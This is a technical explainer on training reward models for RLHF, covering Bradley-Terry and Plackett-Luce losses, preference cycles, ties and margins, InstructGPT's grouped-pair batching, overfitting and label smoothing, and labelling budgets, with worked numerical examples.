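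If the reward function is too simple, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank a candidate below one that every voter likes less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and others, who construct such a case for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. A large neural network has more freedom to separate such candidates, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

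### Preferences that run in a circle

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also give a case that no set of scores can fit.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. To match the first two majorities, red must score higher than blue and blue higher than green. But then red scores higher than green, which contradicts the third majority. The best fit gives all three colours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67% in one direction.

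Each person's ranking is consistent, and only the pooled choices form a circle. One person's choices can also form a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity.

The model rules out circular preferences because it describes many probabilities with few scores. Fang and colleagues note that $n$ options have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while the model has only $n - 1$ free scores. For ten responses, that means nine scores determine 45 probabilities. The scores can fit the data only if the log-odds of preferences add. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C about 88% of the time.

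It is less clear how much circles matter in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* cites a proof that circles become almost certain in large enough problems. But one circle among many responses may do little harm, especially if people consider the responses in it about equally good.

### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a voting rule called the maximal lottery. For each pair of responses $i$ and $j$, let $M_{ij}$ be the number of people who prefer $i$ to $j$ minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery $\pi$ gives each response a probability. It is maximal if no other lottery $\pi'$ beats it on average:

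$$\pi^{\top} M \pi' \geq 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

For Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. For the group of five, it always picks blue. Whenever one option beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

A related training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule for language models. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents it as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each is rewarded when people would prefer its response. The goal of training is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

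The lottery is not always the more attractive choice. Always picking blue gives two of the five people the colour they like least, while red is everyone's first or second choice. Whether blue or red is better depends on whether a narrow majority should decide.

RLHF and Nash learning also agree when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that one response then beats every other by majority vote, and both methods choose it. The case for a lottery therefore depends on how often real preferences depart from the model in ways that change the answer. We can't learn this from examples with a few colours.

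Lambert answers such objections by calling the Bradley-Terry formulas "not a law of nature, but a useful approximation". *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise values the model for its simple loss and does not claim that it captures every source of variation. The Bradley-Terry model is also practical because it lets a reward model score a response without comparing it with another.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

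The Bradley-Terry model was designed for competitors who meet many times. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. It had recorded more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average, which is plenty to estimate one score per model.

In reward modelling, each response usually appears in one comparison, so there are only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. Estimating a separate score for each response would require on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, and the scores would still provide no information about a new response.

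A reward model avoids this problem by learning a rule for computing scores. The underlying language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network computes a score from it. Training on a comparison of two answers about eggs therefore also changes the scores of other answers about cooking times. Sports analysts do something similar when they use a new team's line-up and budget to predict how it will perform.

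Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained this way learns the true gaps between scores as the number of comparisons grows, assuming the true score is a smooth function of a known embedding. Their error bound shrinks very slowly when the embedding has many dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions and a smoothness parameter of 4, a thousand times as much data would reduce the bound's main term by only about 1%. The proof explains why learning from sparse comparisons is possible, but not why tens of thousands of pairs are enough. The likely reason is that pretrained embeddings already organise text well.

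How close the two responses are in quality also matters. Sun and colleagues' analysis favours fairly similar pairs, because the size of a very large score gap is hard to estimate. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 6.9, and it takes hundreds of labels to tell them apart. Luo and colleagues find that clear preferences lead to better guarantees, but they have a different goal. They measure how well the reward model identifies the best response, which is easier when that response is far ahead of the rest.

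### Whether correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. It does not need accurate probabilities, so any transformation of the scores that preserves the order will do. They suggest training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response was chosen or rejected, without using the other response in the pair. The score is the classifier's output before the sigmoid.

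They tested this idea in more than 12,000 training runs, using existing reward models in place of human labellers. To evaluate each result, they generated several responses to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a choice that depends only on the order of the scores.

Policy training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The policy that maximises the training objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Doubling both scores keeps their order but raises that probability to 98%. Correctly ordered scores are therefore enough to pick the best of several responses, but not to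 determine how far training should move the policy from the reference.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several loss functions and found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gave the best balance across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

### Ties, margins and ratings

The basic model does not allow for ties. The InstructGPT team dropped ties from its data, but Christiano and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each side. They left out only the pairs that people said they could not compare. With the vote split this way, the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

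Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. Fang and colleagues list two early versions, by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and by Davidson in 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, the chance that the first response wins outright is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + \kappa s_2} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \log \kappa\big)$$

The constant $\kappa$ is at least 1, and a higher value makes ties more common. If two responses are equally strong and $\kappa$ is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third.

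For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a similar amount inside the sigmoid for a different reason. Labellers had rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and the team wanted stronger preferences to produce wider gaps:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. When the preferred response already scores 2 points higher, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.5 with a margin of 2, compared with 0.12 under the ordinary loss. The team reported that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were clearly different. But the margin also widens the score gaps beyond what the labellers' choices imply, so the ordinary sigmoid formula gives probabilities that are too extreme.

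Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. But *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) objects that the ordinary loss treats all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality, and proposes margins that adapt to each pair.

A reward model can also predict how likely a response is to receive each rating on a scale, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). The chance that one response beats another is then the chance that its rating is higher. These probabilities can represent divided opinion, such as when half of people would rate a response 3 and the other half 5. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every response's quality follows a distribution of the same fixed shape.

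The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. It also labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" to give the ratings an absolute meaning, which pairwise choices alone cannot do. These labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. Their main benefit is that a developer can set a minimum acceptable rating.

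### When strengths stand in for probabilities

A response's strength measures how well it does in comparisons, which can be very different from how often an outcome happens. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that training that treats the two as the same can distort probabilities a model initially had right.

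They studied a language model that predicts the result of a robot arm pushing a cube. It assigns probabilities to 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. They calculated the true probabilities by simulating 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for each push. At first the model was accurate, and its estimates of the chance of an accident in new layouts were off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

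The team then trained the model on comparisons in which a judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. The Bradley-Terry loss used the probabilities the model gave the outcomes as their strengths. After this training, the model gave a total probability of 33% to 43% to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 simulations for that push.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time, on the right half the time and never in the middle, and the prediction closer to the actual outcome wins each comparison. The middle beats the left whenever the cube stops on the right, which is half the time. By symmetry, the middle also beats the right half the time, and left and right split their comparisons evenly. All three predictions therefore have equal strength, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to assign the middle a probability of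 one third.

More comparisons did not help, because the loss has its minimum at the wrong probabilities. The team calculated this minimum before training and predicted that 37.9% of the probability would end up on outcomes that never occur. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule kept this figure below 1.4%. The calculation also showed that the link with the Borda count, which holds when every pair is equally likely to come up, can fail otherwise. In this experiment, most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions, and the order of the strengths differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 cases.

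How much the misplaced probability harmed decisions depended on which outcomes received it. Some went to physically impossible outcomes that counted as accidents, so the model overestimated the danger. With the safety threshold chosen before this training, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the resulting loss, but doing so requires the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the team excluded the impossible outcomes, about 29 percentage points of misplaced probability remained but had little effect on these decisions.

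The main experiments used one small language model, one simulated task and one judge. The loss matches a common way of training a policy directly on preferences, but without a reference policy that varies between responses. Shi and colleagues did not test training with one, so the size of the effect in ordinary chat models is unknown.

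## Training the reward network on all pairs from K responses

Preference pairs often come in groups, because a labeller who has read a prompt can rank several responses to it. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they treated the pairs from such rankings as separate records, their reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples so closely that its predictions on new ones got worse. They solved this by changing how they grouped the pairs.

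### From language model to scoring network

For each token in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on that token and all the tokens before it. In models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, this list typically has about 4,000 numbers.

To build a reward model, developers replace the final layer, which turns the hidden state into token probabilities, with one that has a single output:

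$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h_T + b$$

Here $h_T$ is the hidden state at the last token of the joined prompt and response, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length as $h_T$, and $b$ is a constant that cancels in every comparison. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, but training usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

The score comes from the last token because only its hidden state depends on the whole response. The two answers to the egg question both begin "Boil it for", so their hidden states first differ at the number of minutes.

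Ouyang and colleagues describe the new layer only as a projection that outputs a scalar. Lambert's code shows which position to read. Programs process texts in batches and fill out the shorter ones with padding tokens, so the code finds the last token that isn't padding, which is normally the marker that ends the response.

### InstructGPT's settings

The team trained a single reward model and used it for policies of all sizes.

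| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Size | 6 billion parameters |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 1 |
| Learning rate | $9 \times 10^{-6}$, falling to 10% of that by the end |
| Batch | 64 prompts, each with 4 to 9 responses |
| Ties | Dropped |
| Maximum length | About 1,000 tokens for the prompt and 1,000 for the response |

With about 33,000 prompts in batches of 64, the run took about 520 updates. Raising or lowering the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more epochs clearly worsened the validation loss.

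The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as its reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This mattered particularly because the team also used the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, the network that predicts the score a response will receive. Using a reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed to train the policy. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

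In the paper's main text, the reward model starts from the supervised fine-tuned model. According to the appendix, the final version started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly for question answering and reasoning. The team chose this starting point mainly for historical reasons and got similar results when starting from GPT-3 itself or from the supervised fine-tuned model.

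The starting model mattered more in later experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models and tested whether each scored a correct response higher than incorrect ones. With the same training data, reward models averaged 64.9 when they started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 72.8 when they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 68.2 and 73.3.

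The starting model's strengths also carried over to the reward model. The best reward model built on the small Qwen model scored 71.6 in mathematics, while the best one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.9.

### How much a ranking contains

A ranking of $K$ responses without ties determines the preferred response in every possible pair, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses:

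| Responses ($K$) | Pairs | Pairs that include a given response | Possible orders | Bits needed to record the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 720 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

A batch of 64 prompts with nine responses each contains up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgements. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 36 independent labels can carry up to 36 bits. Nine responses have only 9! = 362,880 possible orders, and recording which one the labeller chose takes $\log_2 362{,}880$, or about 18.5 bits.

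Most of the labels are redundant because they follow from the others. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight labels for neighbouring pairs determine the other 28. Thirty-six yes-or-no labels can form about 69 billion combinations, and only about one in 189,000 of these is a consistent ranking.

Pairs from the same ranking also share errors. If a labeller misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, all eight pairs that contain it get the wrong label. One misreading would affect only one pair if a different person judged each pair.

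The usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry loss assumes that choices are independent and multiplies their probabilities. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, so this product is not the probability of the ranking. The loss can still be useful, because training on each pair moves the gap between its two scores in the right direction on average. But the 36 pairs from one labeller's ranking of nine responses are much weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons.

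### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

The simplest way to use the rankings is to split them into pairs, shuffle all the pairs together and train on them. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

They attribute this to repetition. Each response appears in $K - 1$ pairs, and after shuffling, these pairs usually land in different batches. One pass can therefore update the network on the same response up to $K - 1$ times, or eight times when there are nine responses. The model already tended to overfit when trained on the same data for more than one epoch, and shuffling the pairs had a similar effect within a single epoch.

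A response that a labeller ranks last of nine loses eight comparisons. After the first, the network may lower the response's score because of a general fault, such as failing to answer the question, and may also lower it because of an unusual phrase that has nothing to do with quality. Each further comparison can strengthen the link between that phrase and a low score. By the eighth, the network may predict the label correctly because it has effectively memorised the response, which doesn't help it score new ones.

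Shuffling may also have increased the number of updates. If all 33,000 prompts had nine responses, one epoch would take nearly 19,000 updates with batches of 64 pairs, but only about 520 with batches of 64 prompts. The extra updates might have contributed to the overfitting, depending on the batch size and learning rate.

### Keeping each prompt's pairs together

The team's solution was to treat all the pairs for a prompt as a single batch element. If the responses are numbered from best to worst and there are no ties, the loss for one prompt is

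$$L(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i < j} -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\big)$$

The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. The program averages this loss over the 64 prompts in the batch and then updates the network once. Each response still takes part in $K - 1$ comparisons, but all of these comparisons contribute to the same update.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the model no longer overfitted in one pass over the training data and that its validation accuracy and loss were much better, but they give no figures for the improvement.

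The change also reduces computation. Processing the 36 pairs separately requires 72 scorings, two per pair. If all the pairs are in the same batch element, the network can score each of the nine responses once and reuse the scores across pairs. This requires an eighth as many scorings, and the subtractions and sigmoids that follow take almost no computation by comparison.

In pseudocode, training looks like this:

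```
for batch in batches_of_64_prompts:            # one pass over the data
    total = 0
    for prompt, responses, rank in batch:      # rank 1 is best
        K = number of responses
        score = [reward_model(prompt, y) for y in responses]
        loss = 0
        for every i, j with rank[i] < rank[j]: # skips ties
            loss += -log(sigmoid(score[i] - score[j]))
        total += loss / (K * (K - 1) / 2)
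    update the weights once to reduce total / 64
```

The code calls `reward_model` $K$ times for each prompt, outside the loop over pairs. Lambert notes that the loss is simple to program and that most of the difficulty is in preparing the data and spreading the work over many processors.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) reduces the number of passes further, to one. Its model reads the prompt and all the responses as one text, with separators between responses, and scores each response. For four responses, an ordinary reward model would need four passes, and a judge that compares two responses at a time would need six. The single pass is longer than an ordinary one, so the saving is greatest when the prompt is long, for example when it includes a video. But reading the responses together can make a response's score depend on the others, and in policy training a reward model often has to score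 a response on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The network currently gives them scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, so it has B and C in the wrong order. The six pairs are as follows:

| Pair (preferred first) | Score gap | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
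| A, D | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.214 |
| B, C | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| C, D | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |

The losses add up to 2.786, so the mean loss is 2.786 / 6 = 0.464. The misordered pair, B and C, contributes almost a third of the total.

As before, the strength of the push is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. It lowers the gradient of the preferred response and raises that of the other one by the same amount. Dividing by the six pairs gives the gradient of the mean loss for each score:

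- A wins all three of its pairs: −(0.310 + 0.378 + 0.214) / 6 = −0.150.
- B loses to A and beats C and D: (0.310 − 0.574 − 0.378) / 6 = −0.107.
- C loses to A and B and beats D: (0.378 + 0.574 − 0.310) / 6 = +0.107.
- D loses all three of its pairs: (0.214 + 0.378 + 0.310) / 6 = +0.150.

A training step moves each score against its gradient, so A and B go up while C and D go down. The gradients add up to zero because each pair contributes equal and opposite gradients to its two scores. The gradients of A and D are also exact opposites, as are those of B and C, but only because these scores are symmetric around 0.35.

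If the four scores could move independently, a step of size 1 would change them to 1.150, 0.307, 0.393 and −0.450. The mean loss would fall to 0.401, but B would still score slightly below C. A second step would put them in the right order. In a real network, the scores depend on shared weights, so raising B's score may also raise C's if the two responses are similar.

A's score gets a bigger upward push than B's, although A is already in first place and B is not where it should be. All three of A's comparisons push its score up, while B's defeat by A partly cancels the effect of its two wins. If all four scores started equal, A's gradient would be −0.250 and B's only −0.083. With nine responses and equal starting scores, the fifth-ranked response would have a gradient of zero, because it wins four comparisons and loses four.

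### When the number of responses varies

InstructGPT's rankings varied in length, so dividing by the number of pairs affects how much each prompt counts. Without this division, a prompt with nine responses would add 36 terms to the batch's loss, while a prompt with four would add only 6. The prompts with the longest rankings would then have the most influence on training, and Lambert notes that the reward model could overfit to them.

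Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight if there are no ties. A pair from a ranking of four responses has a weight of 1/6, and a pair from a ranking of nine has a weight of 1/36. The influence of an individual response changes less with $K$ than the weight of a pair does. Each response appears in $K - 1$ pairs, whose combined weight is $2/K$, which is 0.50 for a ranking of four and 0.22 for a ranking of nine.

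Weighting all prompts equally is reasonable if a developer cares about them equally, but it gives little credit for the extra work of ranking more responses. Recording the order of nine responses takes about four times as many bits as recording the order of four. By this measure, weighting prompts equally gives the longer ranking too little weight, while weighting pairs equally gives it too much, since it then counts six times as much as the shorter one.

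If the program drops tied pairs but still divides by $K(K-1)/2$, as in the pseudocode, a prompt with many ties gets less weight. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs would restore its full weight, but a prompt with only one untied pair would then count as much as a prompt with a complete ranking.

### Why fitting the labels fully can fail

Grouping the pairs prevented overfitting within the first epoch, but training for more epochs still made the reward model worse. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) offer an explanation in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, using a problem with only three options and no neural network.

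The true scores of the three options are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the first option wins each comparison with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

The first option should win about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the fitted gap should be close to the true value of 1. But the single comparison has only one outcome. If the first option wins, there is no conflicting label to keep the gap small, so it grows without limit as training continues.

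The third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, its fitted score rises without limit above that of the first option, although its true score is lower. A policy trained on these scores with a weak KL penalty would then almost always choose the third option and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

Zhu and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 9%, the fully fitted scores have an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. In their construction, each of the $n$ comparisons has a $1/n$ chance of involving the rare pair. The rare pair therefore appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse option wins in about 27% of those cases, so both happen roughly 10% of the time.

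Their analysis also shows why stopping early helps. If all scores start out equal, one gradient step on the whole dataset makes the gap between any two options' scores proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses. Suppose the first option wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. Wins minus losses are then 461 for the first option, −462 for the second and 1 for the third. The first option still has the highest score by a wide margin, and its one loss to the third has almost no effect.

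But one step doesn't give accurate scores. It puts the third option far above the second, although the two are equally good, because the second has lost more often. Early stopping protects against rare comparisons but leaves the gaps between scores inaccurate.

In a preference dataset, almost every pair resembles the rare pair in the three-option problem, but a network can still learn because similar responses share features. The theorem concerns scores that can move independently, so it is most relevant when a network is large enough, and trains for long enough, to adjust the score of each training response almost separately.

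### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues first consider subtracting a penalty from each option's score, with a larger penalty for options compared less often. The theory requires the scores to stay within fixed limits, and the right penalty is hard to calculate for a neural network.

They propose an alternative called iterative data smoothing, which changes the labels during training. Each label $z$ starts at 1 if the first response in the pair won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the program moves the label towards the network's own prediction:

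$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 - \lambda)\, z_{\text{old}} + \lambda\, \sigma(\Delta)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how far the label moves. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, a pair's label is 1, and after the first epoch the network gives the preferred response a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, but with a label of 0.72 it is lowest at a gap of 0.94.

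The method relies on the network learning a score gap quickly when many comparisons support it, before the labels have changed much. When only one comparison supports a gap, the network's prediction stays near 0.5, and the label drifts towards 0.5 before the score has moved far. The network therefore keeps the well-supported preferences and is largely unaffected by the isolated ones.

This works only if training stops at a suitable time. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the process has only one stationary point, where the gap is 0 and the label is 0.5. With unlimited training, even well-supported preferences would disappear. They also show that if $\lambda$ is small enough and the learning rate is large enough, the predicted probability for pairs with many comparisons is close to the observed share of wins for a period during training.

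The experiments with neural networks used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, but not its human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the true scores, and the Bradley-Terry model was used to generate choices from them. The team then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these choices. These models began to overfit after one or two epochs with the ordinary loss, but with iterative data smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off.

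The team also trained policies on both kinds of reward model, using the checkpoint of each with the lowest validation loss. The true score began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the smoothed one.

These results support the method under favourable conditions, since the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Softening labels does not correct errors that human labellers share, because the network treats these errors as well-supported preferences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to overfitting alongside the random variation they studied. Unsuitable labels in one epoch could also harm the model, so they returned to the best saved version at the end of each epoch.

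### One epoch or several

Lambert's 2026 book still describes training for one epoch as the most common practice. *RewardBench 2* provides the best evidence for training longer. It tested one, two and three epochs and several learning rates. For eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and training data, the best reward model it listed had trained for two epochs. Several reward models trained for more than one epoch also produced good policies with PPO.

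This shows that a second epoch is not always harmful, but not that two epochs are generally better than one, since the other ten winners used one or three.

The results may differ from InstructGPT's because the datasets were different. *RewardBench 2* used two collections of separate pairs, with about 270,000 and 80,000 comparisons, while InstructGPT had rankings for 33,000 prompts. A larger and more varied dataset is usually harder to memorise.

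The two teams also measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues saw the validation loss rise, whereas *RewardBench 2* mainly measures whether the correct response gets the highest score. A second epoch can raise the loss without lowering accuracy, because it can widen the score gaps until the predicted probabilities are too extreme while the order of the responses stays the same or even improves.

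Similarly, in InstructGPT's supervised stage, the validation loss started to rise after one epoch, but the team trained for 16 because longer training improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. For reward models, the size of the gaps between rewards also matters, because it affects how far a policy moves from the reference policy. A developer considering a second epoch should therefore check both loss and accuracy on new comparisons.

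### More prompts or more responses

A developer with a fixed labelling budget must choose between long rankings for a few prompts and short rankings for many. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to collect comparisons faster. Ranking saves time mainly by reducing how much labellers read. A labeller who ranks nine responses reads the prompt once and each response at least once, and this produces 36 pairs. Labelling those pairs separately would mean reading 72 responses.

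Labelling each pair separately can be expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair in Skywork-Reward-V2 cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. At those prices, labelling all 36 pairs for one prompt would cost $3.60 to $25.20.

But ranking takes more work than a single comparison. Sorting nine responses by comparing two at a time takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, because 18 yes-or-no answers can't distinguish all the possible orders. If judging takes more time than reading, the labeller could have used much of that effort to compare responses to other prompts.

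The most direct evidence on whether reward models benefit more from extra prompts or extra responses comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). They trained reward models on chat, mathematics and programming tasks, then tested each one by having it choose the best of several responses. More training data improved the choices, and adding prompts helped more than adding responses to existing prompts. For mathematics and programming, however, the labels marked each response as correct or incorrect. Additional responses might be more useful when the labels are human rankings, which also distinguish between good answers.

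*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found the opposite when training policies directly on rankings. For the same number of annotations, longer rankings generally improved the policy more than extra prompts did. The benefit was greater for a training method that used the order of the responses than for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A policy has learned from pretraining how to answer many kinds of prompt, so a few prompts may be enough to bring out the desired behaviour. A reward model has to judge responses to whatever prompts come up in policy training, which may explain why it needs more variety.

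The value of an additional response also depends on how different it is from the others. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model to score ten responses to each prompt, then built a dataset from only the two with the middle scores. Training on these pairs of very similar responses worked much worse than training on comparisons between responses to different prompts. Nine nearly identical responses would likewise form many pairs that add little useful information.

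Developers can also generate many responses and ask people to compare only selected pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests this in simulations where the true reward is known. One simulation had 200 prompts with 16 possible responses each, giving 24,000 pairs. The proposed method chooses pairs that should reveal most about which policy is best. At every budget tested, the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible policy was 4–44% smaller than with one earlier selection method and 58–61% smaller than with another.

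Choosing the responses that the reference policy was most likely to write did not give the most informative comparisons. These simulations used simple numerical features instead of real text, and they trained the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. They show that choosing pairs carefully can help, but the benefit for a large reward model could be quite different.

Label quality can matter more than either number. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to a small human-checked set, they saw almost no improvement. After checking and filtering a collection of 16 million pairs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on just 1.8% of it, about 290,000 pairs. This model outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

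The same budget question arises for the data used to test a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) fixed the total number of comparisons and simulated labellers who sorted responses through noisy pairwise comparisons. When the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, test sets with more responses per prompt better predicted its performance. With a small budget, this advantage faded quickly as the number of responses grew. When the reward model was used to train a policy with PPO, more responses per prompt made no significant difference.

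## Using the whole ranking instead of its pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs ignores that one person ordered all the responses together. The Plackett-Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, instead gives a probability to the complete ranking.

### A ranking as a series of choices

In this model, a labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of each pick is the response's strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available. With strengths written as $e^{r}$ and responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

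$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x, y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x, y_j)}}$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because only one response is left to choose after that. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes the factors as a sequence of softmax choices, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

With two responses, only one factor remains, which is the Bradley-Terry model:

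$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to every score still changes nothing, so longer rankings do not supply the missing zero point.

In the earlier example, a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the network scores them 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. Their strengths are 2.718, 1.221, 1.649 and 0.741.

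| Pick | Still available | Chance of this pick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 2.718 / 6.329 = 0.429 | 0.845 |
| B | B, C, D | 1.221 / 3.611 = 0.338 | 1.084 |
| C | C, D | 1.649 / 2.390 = 0.690 | 0.371 |

The ranking has a probability of 0.429 × 0.338 × 0.690, or about 0.10, and a loss of 2.30. The second pick adds the most to the loss because the network scores C above B.

### When labellers record only the best

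If $b$ is the labeller's choice from four responses, the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. The formula uses the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product, so the loss for choosing A in the example is 0.845. Choosing one of four responses gives at most 2 bits of information, compared with 4.6 bits for ranking all four.

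A labeller can also stop partway through a ranking. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) gives the probability of an incomplete ranking as a product with one factor for each place filled. If a labeller names the best three of nine responses in order, the product has three factors, and the labeller doesn't have to order the other six.

### Why the pair loss is not the probability of a ranking

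The six pair losses in the example add up to 2.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.062 instead of 0.10. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, but only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

With these scores, the circular outcomes have a total probability of 53%, although no ranking of the responses can produce one. Excluding them and rescaling the rest raises the probability from 0.062 to 0.13, which still doesn't match the Plackett-Luce probability.

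The two losses also change the scores differently. If all four scores are equal, the summed pair loss raises the best response's score as strongly as it lowers the worst one's, with gradients of −1.5 and +1.5. The whole-ranking loss lowers the worst score more strongly than it raises the best, because the best response takes part in only the first pick and the worst is passed over in all three. Its gradients are −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08, from best to worst.

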